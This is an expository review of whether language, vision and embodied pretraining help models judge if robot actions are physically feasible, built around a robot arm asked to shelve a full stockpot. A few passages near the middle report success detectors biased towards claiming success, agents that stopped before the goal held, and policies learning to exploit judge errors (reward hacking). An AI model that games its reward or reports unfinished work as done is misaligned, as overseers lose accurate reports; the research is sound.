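# Whether multimodal and embodied pretraining closes the gap between plausible and physically feasible actions

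## Plausible actions, feasible actions and rewards

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has to work out which actions make sense, and since about 2022 engineers have often used a language model for this. Because language models learn from descriptions, they can give an action a high score because people often write about actions like it, even if the robot cannot carry it out. Robotics groups have also trained models on images, questions about robot scenes, robot actions, video and the results of attempted actions, and any of these might correct the error.

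Suppose a cook tells a robot arm to put a full stockpot on a shelf, an ordinary request in a kitchen. The arm is a Franka Research 3, a seven-jointed research arm. *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (Franka Robotics, 2026) gives it a rated payload of 3 kg and a reach of 855 mm. Eight litres of soup weigh about 8 kg, and the steel pot brings the total to 9 or 10 kg, roughly three times the rated payload. The arm could presumably hold somewhat more than 3 kg in a favourable posture, but for practical purposes this lift is impossible. Franka Robotics also limits each of the three wrist joints to 12 newton-metres of torque, and a 9.5 kg pot exceeds that once its centre of mass is some 13 cm to the side of a wrist axis.

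### Two quantities

Plausibility is a model's score for a description in its context. For a language model the usual score is

$$\mathrm{Pl}_\theta(a \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $a$ is the description of the action, split into $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $w_1$ to $w_n$. The context $c$ is what the model receives beforehand, $\theta$ stands for the model's trained parameters, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each token after the ones before it. The sum is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more expected the description. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this sum in *Is This Just Fantasy?* as one way to rank sentences about chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire and "yesterday". Another common version is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" when the model is given a question such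 as "Can the robot move this?"

Neither version refers to a robot unless $c$ mentions one. If the context gives both the robot's payload and the pot's weight, a current frontier model will probably answer "No", so plausibility and feasibility can agree. They diverge when the context lacks the weight, or when nobody has written down the robot's limits. Earlier work on physical plausibility shows what the score is based on. In *Can a Gorilla Ride a Camel?*, Porada, Suleman and Cheung (2019) built their training set from events attested in a large corpus. People often put stockpots on shelves, but a corpus that describes this is unlikely to include what the robot's arm can lift.

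Feasibility is a property of the robot and its surroundings, whatever any model makes of them:

$$F_T(s,g) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} \Pr\nolimits_\pi\left(s_t \in G_g \text{ for some } t \le T \mid s_0 = s\right)$$

The state $s$ is the complete physical situation at the start, including things a camera may not capture, such as how full the pot is. $G_g$ is the set of states in which the goal $g$ holds, meaning that the pot is upright and full on the shelf and the gripper has let go. $T$ is the time limit and $s_t$ is the state at time $t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule or network that chooses the robot's actions from its observations, and $\Pi$ contains every policy available to this robot, given its motors, sensors and safety limits. $\Pr_\pi$ is the probability of the event in brackets when the robot follows $\pi$, and "sup" (supremum) is the highest such probability, or the value that the best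 policies approach if no policy reaches it.

The formula comes from the mathematics of Markov decision processes, models in which each action leads to possible next states with fixed probabilities. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) gives the version without a time limit, called maximal reachability probability, and *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines what it means to reach a target within $k$ steps. Turning $F_T$ into a yes or no requires a threshold, such as 0.95, and a sensible threshold is higher for boiling soup than for an empty pot.

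Whether the goal is feasible depends on both $T$ and $\Pi$. With a ladle and half an hour, the arm could perhaps lift the empty pot and then carry the soup up in portions. The goal would then be feasible, although lifting the full pot still would not be. With one minute and no ladle, $F_T$ is practically zero.

### Four questions about one pot

People conflate at least four questions when they ask whether an action is possible. For the pot, each question has a different pattern of answers.

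| Request | Can it happen at all? | Can some agent do it? | Can this arm do it from here? | Will this policy succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pot hanging in mid-air above the shelf | no | no | no | no |
| Return every drop of soup that has soaked into the floorboards | in principle | no | no | no |
| Put the full pot on the shelf within a minute | yes | yes | no | no |
| Put the empty pot there, with a policy that has only handled mugs | yes | yes | yes | probably not |
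| Put the empty pot there, with a policy that has practised on pots | yes | yes | yes | usually |

Along a row, answers can change only from yes to no, because $\Pr_\pi \le F_T(s,g) \le \sup_r F_T^{\,r}(s,g)$, where $\Pr_\pi$ is one policy's chance of reaching the goal in time and $r$ ranges over all agents. One agent that could handle the full pot is a UR10e industrial arm, provided that its gripper weighs no more than 2 or 3 kg. The arm has a payload of 12.5 kg and a reach of 1300 mm, according to Universal Robots' *UR10e Technical Specifications* (2021).

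The words "from here" also matter. If the shelf is 1.2 m from the base, the Franka arm cannot place even an empty pot on it. *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that a reasonable placement target may lie outside the robot's workspace. In its roadmap *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), Grid Robotics makes a related distinction between general knowledge of how inverse kinematics (the calculation of joint angles that bring the hand to a given pose) works and the ability to judge whether this robot can reach the pose in its current state. A model may understand inverse kinematics and still be unable to make that judgment.

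What the robot can do and what its policy will do are the easiest pair to confuse, because experiments only run particular policies. Nobody can search all of $\Pi$ for a real kitchen, so a measured success rate estimates a lower bound on feasibility, and sometimes a loose one. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports success rates from 22% to 85% for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same 42 tasks of RoboDojo, a robot benchmark, depending on the software around the model and the test protocol. The 22% figure badly underestimates the feasibility of those tasks, although part of the spread may come from larger action budgets, which amount to a larger $T$.

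Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-VLM*, are unusually explicit about which of these they estimate. Their humanoid robot walks over rough ground and may push obstacles out of its way. They define an object's movability as the probability that the deployed robot and controller can move it, so the estimate applies to one policy. They start with the Yes/No score $z$ of a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images or video as input. This score does not take the robot into account. They then add a correction $\Delta$, fitted to about 20,000 simulated pushes of some 400 objects by the same controller, and convert the sum into a probability with the logistic function: $\hat p = \sigma(z + \Delta)$. For example, using invented numbers, a score of 2 alone gives a probability of 0.88, and a correction of −4 for a heavy crate lowers it to 0.12. For objects unlike any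 in the simulated trials, the correction shrinks towards zero, leaving only the VLM score. A better controller would also make the correction out of date, even on the same robot.

### Kinds of model, by training data

Any model that scores an action, a plan or a recorded behaviour can serve as a judge. The candidates differ in their training data. A plain language model is trained on text, and a VLM is also trained on images, mostly from the web with captions. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) notes that robot systems of 2021 and 2022 built on such data had few recordings of their own and had to generalise from proxy sources instead of direct physical trials. An embodied-reasoning model is a VLM trained further on questions about physical scenes, robot tasks and their outcomes. Examples include Google's Gemini Robotics-ER and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1.

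A vision-language-action model (VLA) is further trained on robot trajectories, which pair camera images and instructions with the commands that moved the robot. It outputs actions but doesn't predict whether they will work, so using it to evaluate actions takes an extra step.

World models predict how a scene will develop. They can learn from video alone, but action-conditioned models, which predict the result of a given action, also need data that link actions to their effects. Some world models predict the pixels of future frames, while others predict only a learned summary of those frames (latent prediction). In *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish world models from policies, reward models and value functions (estimates of future reward), none of which by itself models how the world changes. They also warn that a predicted future can look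 right and still get contact or action feasibility wrong, which is the same error as in the stockpot example but in predicted images. Finally, some judges learn from attempts that someone has labelled as successes or failures. Of these sources of training data, only the labelled attempts directly record what a particular robot managed to do.

### Where the judgment enters a reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to collect more reward. Writing a reward by hand for every household task is impractical, so researchers are interested in automated judges. A feasibility judgment can be used to choose which goals to reward, to multiply another score, or to evaluate an attempt afterward.

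ELLM ("Exploring with LLMs"), the method introduced in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), is a clear early example of the filter on goals. Its agent explores Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, without being given a task. The paper expands the agent's action set from 17 to 260 verb-noun pairs, which lets it attempt impossible actions such as drinking a skeleton. At each step, a program turns the true game state into a caption ("You see plant, tree, and skeleton"), the language model Codex suggests goals, and the method drops those already achieved in the episode. A second model compares a caption of the agent's latest action with each remaining goal. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the agent receives that similarity as its reward; otherwise it receives nothing.

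Du and colleagues want suggestions that are "feasible", but they build the term from mixed parts. Chopping a tree should rank above drinking one, which is a matter of feasibility. Drinking water should also rank above walking into lava, and walking into lava is entirely feasible; people just rarely want it. Their count of what Codex proposed and what the agent was then paid for separates the cases better:

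| Kind of goal (example) | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Good (chop tree) | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the context (mine stone without a pickaxe) | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense (mine grass) | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game (place lava) | 5.0% | 0% |

Most of the 5% of goals that were impossible were still plausible. Building a house, for example, is sensible and fits the scene, but the game does not allow it. These goals did not harm training, since an agent that cannot reach a goal never collects the reward for it. With a different prompt, the impossible share rose to 24.5% and the good share fell to 34.1%, but the agent still explored well. Goals that went against common sense did earn rewards, because the experimenters counted a goal as achieved once the agent tried the action in front of the right object.

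A goal filter does more harm by excluding feasible goals than by admitting infeasible ones. Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which the agent needs before it can mine stone, so the agent was never rewarded for making one. ELLM still unlocked about six achievements per episode, compared with nine for a version with perfect goals and fewer than three for agents that sought only novelty. It is doubtful that infeasible goals are as harmless on hardware, because a real arm that spends an afternoon tugging at a 10 kg pot loses that time even if it earns no reward.

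The feasibility judgment can be used as a factor that multiplies an action's usefulness score, so a very useful action with no chance of success scores zero. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) describes SayCan, which combines a language model's scores for possible actions with learned estimates of what the robot's skills can achieve. Multiplying requires more accurate judgments than filtering, because each value must be the right size, at least relative to the alternatives, while a filter only needs it to fall on the right side of a threshold.

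Yoon and colleagues' planner shows why, although it computes costs rather than rewards. It weights the remaining route after a successful push by $\hat p$, and the retreat after a failed one by $1 - \hat p$. Suppose the robot is already at the obstacle and has 10 m left to travel if the push works, 40 m if it fails, and 20 m if it takes a detour instead. Pushing shortens the expected route only if $10\hat p + 40(1-\hat p) < 20$, which requires $\hat p$ to exceed two thirds. If a judge gives a probability of 0.8 where the observed rate is 0.5, the robot pushes and travels 25 m on average. Such a judge lacks calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed rates of success.

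A verdict on a finished attempt is a judgment of whether the goal holds after one rollout (a complete run of the policy), not a forecast. A correct "yes" shows that the robot can achieve the goal with some probability above zero, but a correct "no" may only mean that the policy was clumsy. *FailBench* (2026) tests VLMs as judges of finished attempts, with one yes or no per attempt, on recordings from fourteen sources, all of them showing tabletop arms with two-jawed grippers. The paper states that a good score does not show that a judge can spot a bad plan or predict a failure.

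*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* separates whether the system accepted a request, whether execution ended, whether the physical effect holds and whether that effect is what the user wanted. An arm can close its gripper, travel to the shelf, open the gripper and finish without an error message while the pot is still on the stove. The same roadmap describes success detectors as biased towards reporting success. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that some agents stopped before the required physical state held, and that letting an agent review its own work sometimes reversed a correct judgment.

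A false positive, where the judge accepts a failed or impossible behaviour, does the most harm in a verdict, because the failure itself is then rewarded. Du and colleagues saw this with ELLM when they replaced the game's perfect captions of the agent's actions with those of a trained captioner. The agent was then rewarded for things it had not done, often where two achievements shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". Exploration suffered somewhat but did not collapse. A policy that trains for long against such a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

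## What a model can learn about physical possibility from text

A language model trained only on text has never seen or lifted a pot. Philosophers and linguists have argued that such a model cannot know what the word "pot" means. Their arguments combine several claims, only some of which matter for judging whether a robot can lift a pot.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asked how words and other symbols come to be connected with the things they stand for. His main target was the symbolic AI of the time, in which programs manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Harnad argued that such a program handles symbols by their shape alone, so nothing it does depends on what they mean. Any meaning comes from the people who interpret them. Defining one symbol by means of others does not help, because those need meanings too. Harnad compared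 this to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. He concluded that at least some symbols must get their meaning in another way, and proposed that they get it through the senses, from a learned ability to pick out horses, say, or stripes.

On Harnad's account, a system can learn a lot from text but could not begin with it. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn from one sentence that a zebra looks like a striped horse, and then recognise the first zebra they see.

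Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to convey with it, which usually concerns something outside language. A language model's training data contain only form. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because form alone does not carry enough information to recover it.

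Bender and Koller (2020) use a thought experiment to argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of the messages. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one islander, handling small talk well. When the other islander invents a coconut catapult and asks for an opinion, the octopus replies with praise like that in earlier messages. It could not build the catapult, because it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. When an angry bear appears and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice.

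The octopus praises the catapult because such replies are common, whether or not the catapult works, so it is judging plausibility. The bear example is harder to interpret because the octopus fails for several reasons at once. It does not know what "stick" refers to, it knows too little about how sticks and bears behave because the islanders rarely wrote about that, and it cannot see what is lying on the beach. A model trained on trillions of words knows much more than the octopus about how sticks and bears behave, but it still does not know what is on the beach.

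### Two replies

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière observe that language models face a problem analogous to Harnad's symbol grounding problem, although they compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They distinguish five things that people have called grounding, and argue that the one at issue is whether a model's internal states are about things in the world. They draw on a family of theories from the philosophy of mind, which hold that a state is about something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so through learning or selection. People who dealt with real pots wrote the training text, so a causal chain runs from the pots through the writers to the model. It is less clear that training a model to predict the next word gives any internal state the function of tracking pots,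 as opposed to words about pots. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the case is strongest for models tuned on human feedback, because people then reward answers partly for being true. They also argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, are less generous. In their view language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, by exploiting content that people have already grounded. They compare two routes from a person's situation $h$ to a set of propositions about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them, which yields the set $P_{\text{human}}(h)$. On the other route, the person writes a prompt and interprets what the model returns, which yields $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$. The model's answer is sound if

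$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

and any proposition that falls outside the human set is a hallucination. People also have direct experience of the world, and nothing on the model's route corresponds to it.

Floridi and colleagues accept that a sound answer can still be false, since the texts may have misled the human reader too. Borrowed grounding can therefore give a model at most what an ideally well-read person could learn from reading alone. That includes a lot about physics in general, but almost nothing about a particular pot that nobody has written about.

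The two replies differ on whether the meaning belongs to the model or only to its readers, but settling this would not change any of the model's answers about the pot.

### Three sceptical claims

Someone who says that a language model cannot know what is physically possible may have any of these in mind:

- Text cannot give words their reference, so the model's word "pot" is not about pots.
- Text cannot teach general physical regularities, for example that a heavier load needs more torque.
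- Text cannot tell a model the state of the scene before it, such as how full this pot is and how far away the shelf is.

To judge feasibility, a model needs information about the scene's starting state and must use physical regularities to predict the results of the robot's actions. It does not have to link words to the objects they refer to. An engineer could connect a scale to a spreadsheet that compares each weight with the arm's payload. The spreadsheet would correctly reject the full stockpot, though nobody would say it understands the word "pot". The engineer or a camera system would have to match each weight to the right pot, but that can be done outside the spreadsheet.

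A model's scores can serve as a reward if they rise and fall with what the robot can do. This is enough even if the model has learned only patterns among words, without linking the words to the things they refer to, though that would matter a great deal to whether the model understands physics.

The claim about the scene holds even if the claim about reference is false. Suppose the cook phones a robotics engineer who has handled hundreds of pots and asks whether the arm can put "the stockpot" on the shelf. The engineer's words refer to real things, but she still has to ask how full the pot is.

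The limit is easy to put into numbers. Take all the scenes in which a judge would receive exactly the same prompt, and let $q$ be the share of them in which the action is feasible. A judge that receives nothing else has to treat all these scenes alike, so its expected accuracy cannot exceed

$$\max(q,\ 1-q)$$

If the pot is light enough in four cases out of ten, the judge can reach at most 60% accuracy, by always answering "No". If it gives probabilities instead, its best answer is 0.4 every time. It would then be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell a full pot from an empty one. More training text would not help, because the prompt doesn't say how full the pot is.

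Floridi and colleagues derive a logical version of the same limit. When several situations lead to the same prompt $c'$, a model can only be sure of a sound answer if it keeps to

$$\bigcap_{h\,:\,p(h)=c'} P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

where $p(h)$ is the prompt that a person in situation $h$ would write. The intersection contains only what holds in all of those situations. For the stockpot, "it depends on the weight" is in the intersection, while "the arm can lift it" and "the arm cannot lift it" are both outside.

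Training text doesn't contain the facts about a particular scene, but a prompt can if someone measures them and writes them in. The captions in ELLM supplied such facts about the game. In a kitchen, the information has to come from a camera, a scale or a failed attempt.

People born blind acquire many visual concepts, which suggests that language can convey a good deal that others learn by looking. The most direct evidence on whether language models can learn physical regularities from text comes from sentences about impossible events.

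### Impossible, unlikely and merely odd

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five models in *Event knowledge in large language models*, using pairs of short sentences that mostly contain the same words in a different order. A model got a pair right if it gave the sensible sentence the higher score. For left-to-right models, this score was the summed log-probability used as $\mathrm{Pl}_\theta$ above. The models date from 2018 (BERT) to 2023 (the 30-billion-parameter MPT, added in a later version of the paper). All are base models, trained only to predict words.

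In 128 sentence pairs, swapping the nouns usually produced something impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". The models got 93% to 98% of these right, and the averaged ratings of human participants got all of them right. In another 129 pairs, the swapped version was only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". The models scored between 74% and 84% on these, compared with 95% for people. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but the gap had not closed at 30 billion parameters.

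Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias may partly explain why language models distinguish possible from impossible events better than likely from unlikely ones. People tend to write about unusual events and leave ordinary ones unsaid, so unlikely events are overrepresented in text, while impossible events rarely appear. This seems to help with judging feasibility, which depends on the line between possible and impossible. Comparisons of text models with their image-trained versions test whether images correct the reporting bias.

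In these sentences, "impossible" means that a noun doesn't fit the verb. A laptop cannot buy anything because "buy" requires a buyer that is alive or at least acts like it. Linguists call this requirement a selectional restriction, and a model could learn it as a fact about the verb rather than about the physical world. "The arm lifted the pot" breaks no selectional restriction, even if the pot is too heavy for the arm to lift. Consistent with this, a classifier that learned to separate possible from impossible events using the models' activations (the internal numbers a network computes on the way to its output) did worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones.

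In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) deal more directly with physics. They wrote 70 openings and gave each one four endings, one per category. In the first experiment, 149 people sorted the phrases into the categories. In the second, 50 other people rated how likely each event was.

| Category | "Smashing a pumpkin using…" | Responses that matched the category | Mean likelihood (0–100) |
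|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | a hammer | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | a boulder | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a leaf | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a number | 83% | 4.2 |

Hu and colleagues measured the models' surprisal, the negative log-probability of the ending given the opening, averaged over the ending's tokens. They tested three sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and two of Llama 3 (2024). In all five, mean surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. A model based only on counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens did not separate these categories, so the neural models must be doing more than recalling which words occur together. Word frequency cannot explain the result for inconceivable endings either, since those are on average the most common in text. They also tracked OLMo-7B, a 2024 model with public snapshots from its training. The difference between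 improbable and impossible endings, which is the one most needed for judging feasibility, emerged last.

Knowing that a leaf will not smash a pumpkin requires some idea of stiffness and force, and these models learned enough from text to rank such endings on average. The flat claim that text cannot teach physical regularities is therefore hard to defend. The result is still coarse, because it concerns category averages and none of the 70 openings depends on whether something weighs 2 kg or 9 kg. The categories are also not sharp, since people classified 12% of the impossible phrases as improbable and 24% as nonsense.

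A robot often has to choose between an odd action that works and a familiar-sounding one that does not. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) cites an old example from psychology in which a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills a sweater with leaves, which is unusual but works, or with water, which does not. In an earlier study of such sentences, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that BERT and RoBERTa did not reliably prefer the workable option, while GPT-3 did on average.

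Michaelov and colleagues separated whether an event is possible from two things that usually accompany possibility, how typical the event is and how closely a word is related to its context. The sentences in each pair differ by a single word, such as the word for who discovered the cure for a disease. Their score table covers 40 base models, the newest from late 2024, on just over 150 English pairs per comparison, where guessing would score 0.5.

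| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Accuracy across 40 models | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 0.955–1.000 | 1.000 |
| doctor | medication (related) | 0.858–0.981 | 0.935 |
| patient (atypical, related) | stamp | 0.871–0.987 | 0.974 |
| patient | medication | 0.690–0.794 | 0.729 |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | stamp | 0.684–0.845 | 0.748 |
| guest | medication | 0.168–0.426 | 0.168 |

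When the possible word is unrelated to the context and the impossible one is related, every model scores below chance. Random guessing would get about half the pairs right, so Gemma 2's score of 0.168 means that it consistently favors the related word. On the equivalent Mandarin sentences, with only about 57 pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.224 to 0.500 across 25 models.

Scale did not help within the range the paper covers. The 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots, scored 0.458 on the hardest comparison before training and 0.290 after it. Over the same training, its accuracy on "doctor" against "medication" rose from 0.426 to 0.923. In a separate analysis of individual sentence pairs, relatedness, typicality and word frequency each shifted the results when the others were held constant.

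These impossible sentences again put lifeless things in roles that need living ones, so they don't measure knowledge of mechanics. They do show that relatedness can easily override the distinction between possible and impossible events, which the same models draw almost perfectly when relatedness favors the possible one. For example, a robot could wedge a door open with a bag of rice, though the description sounds odd. A planner that ranks descriptions by their probability might well prefer to use the doorbell, which is screwed to the wall, because doorbells are more closely associated with doors.

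### Why the score can fail when the model has the information

A language model is trained to predict text, and which word comes next depends not only on what is physically possible but also on topic, word frequency, and whether the text is a fairy tale, among other things. Even a model that predicted text perfectly would therefore sometimes misjudge what can happen.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the failure happens. Suppose a word gains 2 units of log-probability for making the event possible and 3 for being related to the context. "Guest" gets 2 for possibility, and "medication" gets 3 for relatedness. The impossible sentence comes out about 2.7 times as probable, even though the model correctly penalized it for impossibility, because the relatedness term is larger.

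Kauf and colleagues' data suggest that much of the score does come from such other terms. If a score mainly reflected plausibility, a sentence's score would be a poor predictor of its score with the nouns swapped. People's ratings of the two versions showed no positive correlation, but the models' scores correlated at 0.57 to 0.95, so they depended largely on the words themselves, regardless of who did what to whom. Rewording also had a large effect on the models' scores. When synonyms were used to keep the same meaning ("The instructor purchased the computer"), people's ratings correlated at 0.90 and the models' scores at only 0.27 to 0.56.

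Lepori and colleagues therefore looked at the activations. They took the 70 items by Hu and colleagues and paired sentences that differ in category, for example a probable and an impossible one. For each pair $i$ they recorded the activations at the final full stop, $r_i^+$ and $r_i^-$, in one layer of the network, and averaged the differences:

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^+ - r_i^-\right)$$

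The result $\bar v$ is a direction in activation space. Inconsistent differences between the sentences, such as topic or word length, tend to cancel in the average, leaving what consistently separates the categories. To classify a new pair, one computes the dot product of each sentence's activations with $\bar v$ and checks which is larger.

Lepori and colleagues also applied these directions to three other sets of sentences, including those of Kauf and colleagues and the English source material that Michaelov and colleagues used. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories they could test. The advantage also held on the adversarial pairs, in which relatedness or shared wording favors the wrong answer. In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the directions worked less well, and sentence probability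 worked better for some distinctions.

The clearest example is Gemma 2 9B, the model that scored 0.168 above. Lepori and colleagues fitted two simple statistical models to predict what share of people would call an event possible, one using Gemma's sentence probabilities and the other using its positions along three such directions.

| "Someone is about to…" | Predicted from probability | Predicted from activations | People who said "possible" |
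|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| clean a road | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| clean a cloud | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 0.59 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The last three rows matter most for robots because they differ only in a quantity. Sentence probability barely changes when hours become years. The estimate from the activations changes more, but not enough, since five years still gets a one-in-four chance. Six selected examples cannot show how well a model handles quantities in general, and "5 years" and "5 hours" differ much more than 9 kg and 3 kg.

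Lepori and colleagues classify sentences like the one about the laptop as "inconceivable", so only part of their evidence concerns events that break a law of physics or biology. Also, a direction that researchers can find in a model may not affect what the model writes. Lepori and colleagues did steer a model's output by adding these directions to its activations, but they describe that evidence as preliminary.

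### What this means for using a model as a judge

The probability a language model assigns to a description is a poor measure of feasibility, and there are better ways to judge it. SayCan avoids the worst of this problem because it does not rely on the language model for feasibility. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also read its activations directly. The labelled pairs for this could come from the robot's own successes and failures instead of sentences about cakes and pumpkins, although none of these papers includes such an experiment.

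The simplest change is to ask the model directly whether an event is possible. When the prompt is "Can a medication discover a cure?", the model has to predict "Yes" or "No", and the close relation between "medication" and "cure" no longer favours either answer so directly. The answer is still a prediction of text and may have other biases, such as a general preference for "Yes". Because rewording affected the older models' scores so much, it also seems prudent to ask the question in several ways and distrust an answer that changes.

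The four studies of impossible events support this advice only indirectly, because they test base models from 2018 to 2024 without asking them questions. A 2026 frontier model, tuned to follow instructions and able to reason before it answers, would very probably say that medications and stamps don't make discoveries. That answer would not show whether the model also keeps impossible steps out of plans it writes freely.

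*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) provides some evidence on that difference. It tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract nouns such as "justice". In one experiment, the models listed the properties that came to mind, and the researchers sorted these into types such as sensory or emotional content. The correlation with people's lists was at most 0.37, whereas two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. In another experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including colour, touch and emotion. The best model reached a correlation of about 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 for people. Larger models were better at the ratings but not reliably better at the free lists.

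Chlapanis and colleagues studied justice and did not test feasibility, but the pattern resembles the one in the older models. The information is available when a question calls for it, but the model uses it less when it writes freely. If planning works the same way, a model may propose a step that it would reject if asked about that step alone. Asking a separate feasibility question about each step would then be worth the extra computation.

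The question should also allow a third answer, that the judge needs more information. If the prompt allows only "Yes" or "No" and the pot's weight is missing, the judge has to guess, and a reward based on its answer would not distinguish that guess from knowledge. If the judge can reply that it needs the weight, the robot can try tilting the pot or ask the cook before it commits to the lift.

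## What images add

A judge cannot learn from text about physics that the pot in front of the robot is full. A VLM can get this from a camera image if the pot has no lid. Training on images might also teach a model general facts about objects that people rarely write down, which it could use even without a picture of the scene. Researchers have looked for both benefits, and the evidence for the second is much weaker.

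### How developers build a VLM from a text model

Developers build many VLMs by adding a vision encoder, a network already trained to turn images into vectors, to a finished language model. The usual kind of encoder cuts the image into small square patches and produces a vector for each. A small network then converts these vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors, so that the model can process patches and words in one sequence. Developers then train the combined system, usually on questions about images, and this also changes the language model's weights (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026, *A Failure of Imagination*).

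The vision encoder often comes from contrastive training, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP (2021). An image encoder and a text encoder each turn their input into a vector of length 1. For image $i$ in a batch of $N$ captioned images, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector of the image, $v_i$ is the vector of its caption, and $v_j$ runs over all the captions in the batch. The dot product is larger when two vectors point more closely in the same direction, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences between these products. A second term of the same form compares each caption with all the images in the batch.

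This loss rewards whatever distinguishes an image's own caption from the others in the batch. If the other captions are about dogs and bicycles, recognising a pot is enough. Encoding the pot's weight doesn't lower the loss unless the captions mention weight and the picture gives some sign of it.

Other VLMs learn to predict a caption from the image, and the same problem arises. A photograph of a kitchen shows many things that nobody would bother to write down, but training mainly rewards the model for learning what helps it predict the caption. Images can therefore only partly correct the reporting bias of text, because people also wrote the captions.

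### General knowledge

Researchers test whether images have improved a model's general knowledge by giving a VLM and a comparable text model the same written questions, without pictures.

In *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?*, an early and well-controlled study, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021) compared VideoBERT and VisualBERT each with a version trained on the same words without the images. VideoBERT had been trained on about 300,000 cooking videos and their transcribed speech, and VisualBERT on captioned photographs. In one test, the models had to choose which of two methods would achieve a physical goal, such as using steel wool or a cotton ball to remove the gloss from furniture.

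Yun and colleagues tried three kinds of classifier on top of each model. The image-trained version beat its text-only twin in five of the six comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points, and lost the sixth by 0.4. All scores were between 54% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The VideoBERT twin, which was trained on only the speech from the videos, beat the original BERT by 1.0 to 2.4 points, so the words that came with the videos made more difference than the video itself.

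These models had little more than 100 million parameters. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested much larger ones in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. Their test, PerceptualQA, has 1,400 four-option multiple-choice questions about what people learn through the senses, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether the elbows are higher than the hips when the hands are behind the back. In four cases, they could compare a VLM with the text model it was built on. The touch questions in the last column cover properties such as weight and hardness.

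| Text model → VLM built on it | All questions | Touch questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 38.25% → 41.64% | 38.0% → 49.0% |
| Mistral-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 42.96% → 45.64% | 65.5% → 66.5% |
| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.36% → 51.00% | 62.0% → 64.0% |
| Qwen2-72B → Qwen2-VL-72B | 62.32% → 63.89% | 84.0% → 86.5% |
| People | 86.00% | 88.0% |

The average gain over all questions was 2.32 points, which Yang and colleagues count as no clear advantage. The gain may still be real, because all four pairs improved, which would happen only one time in sixteen if images made no difference. But the VLMs had also trained on extra text in captions and dialogues, and Yun and colleagues' result suggests that such text can help by itself.

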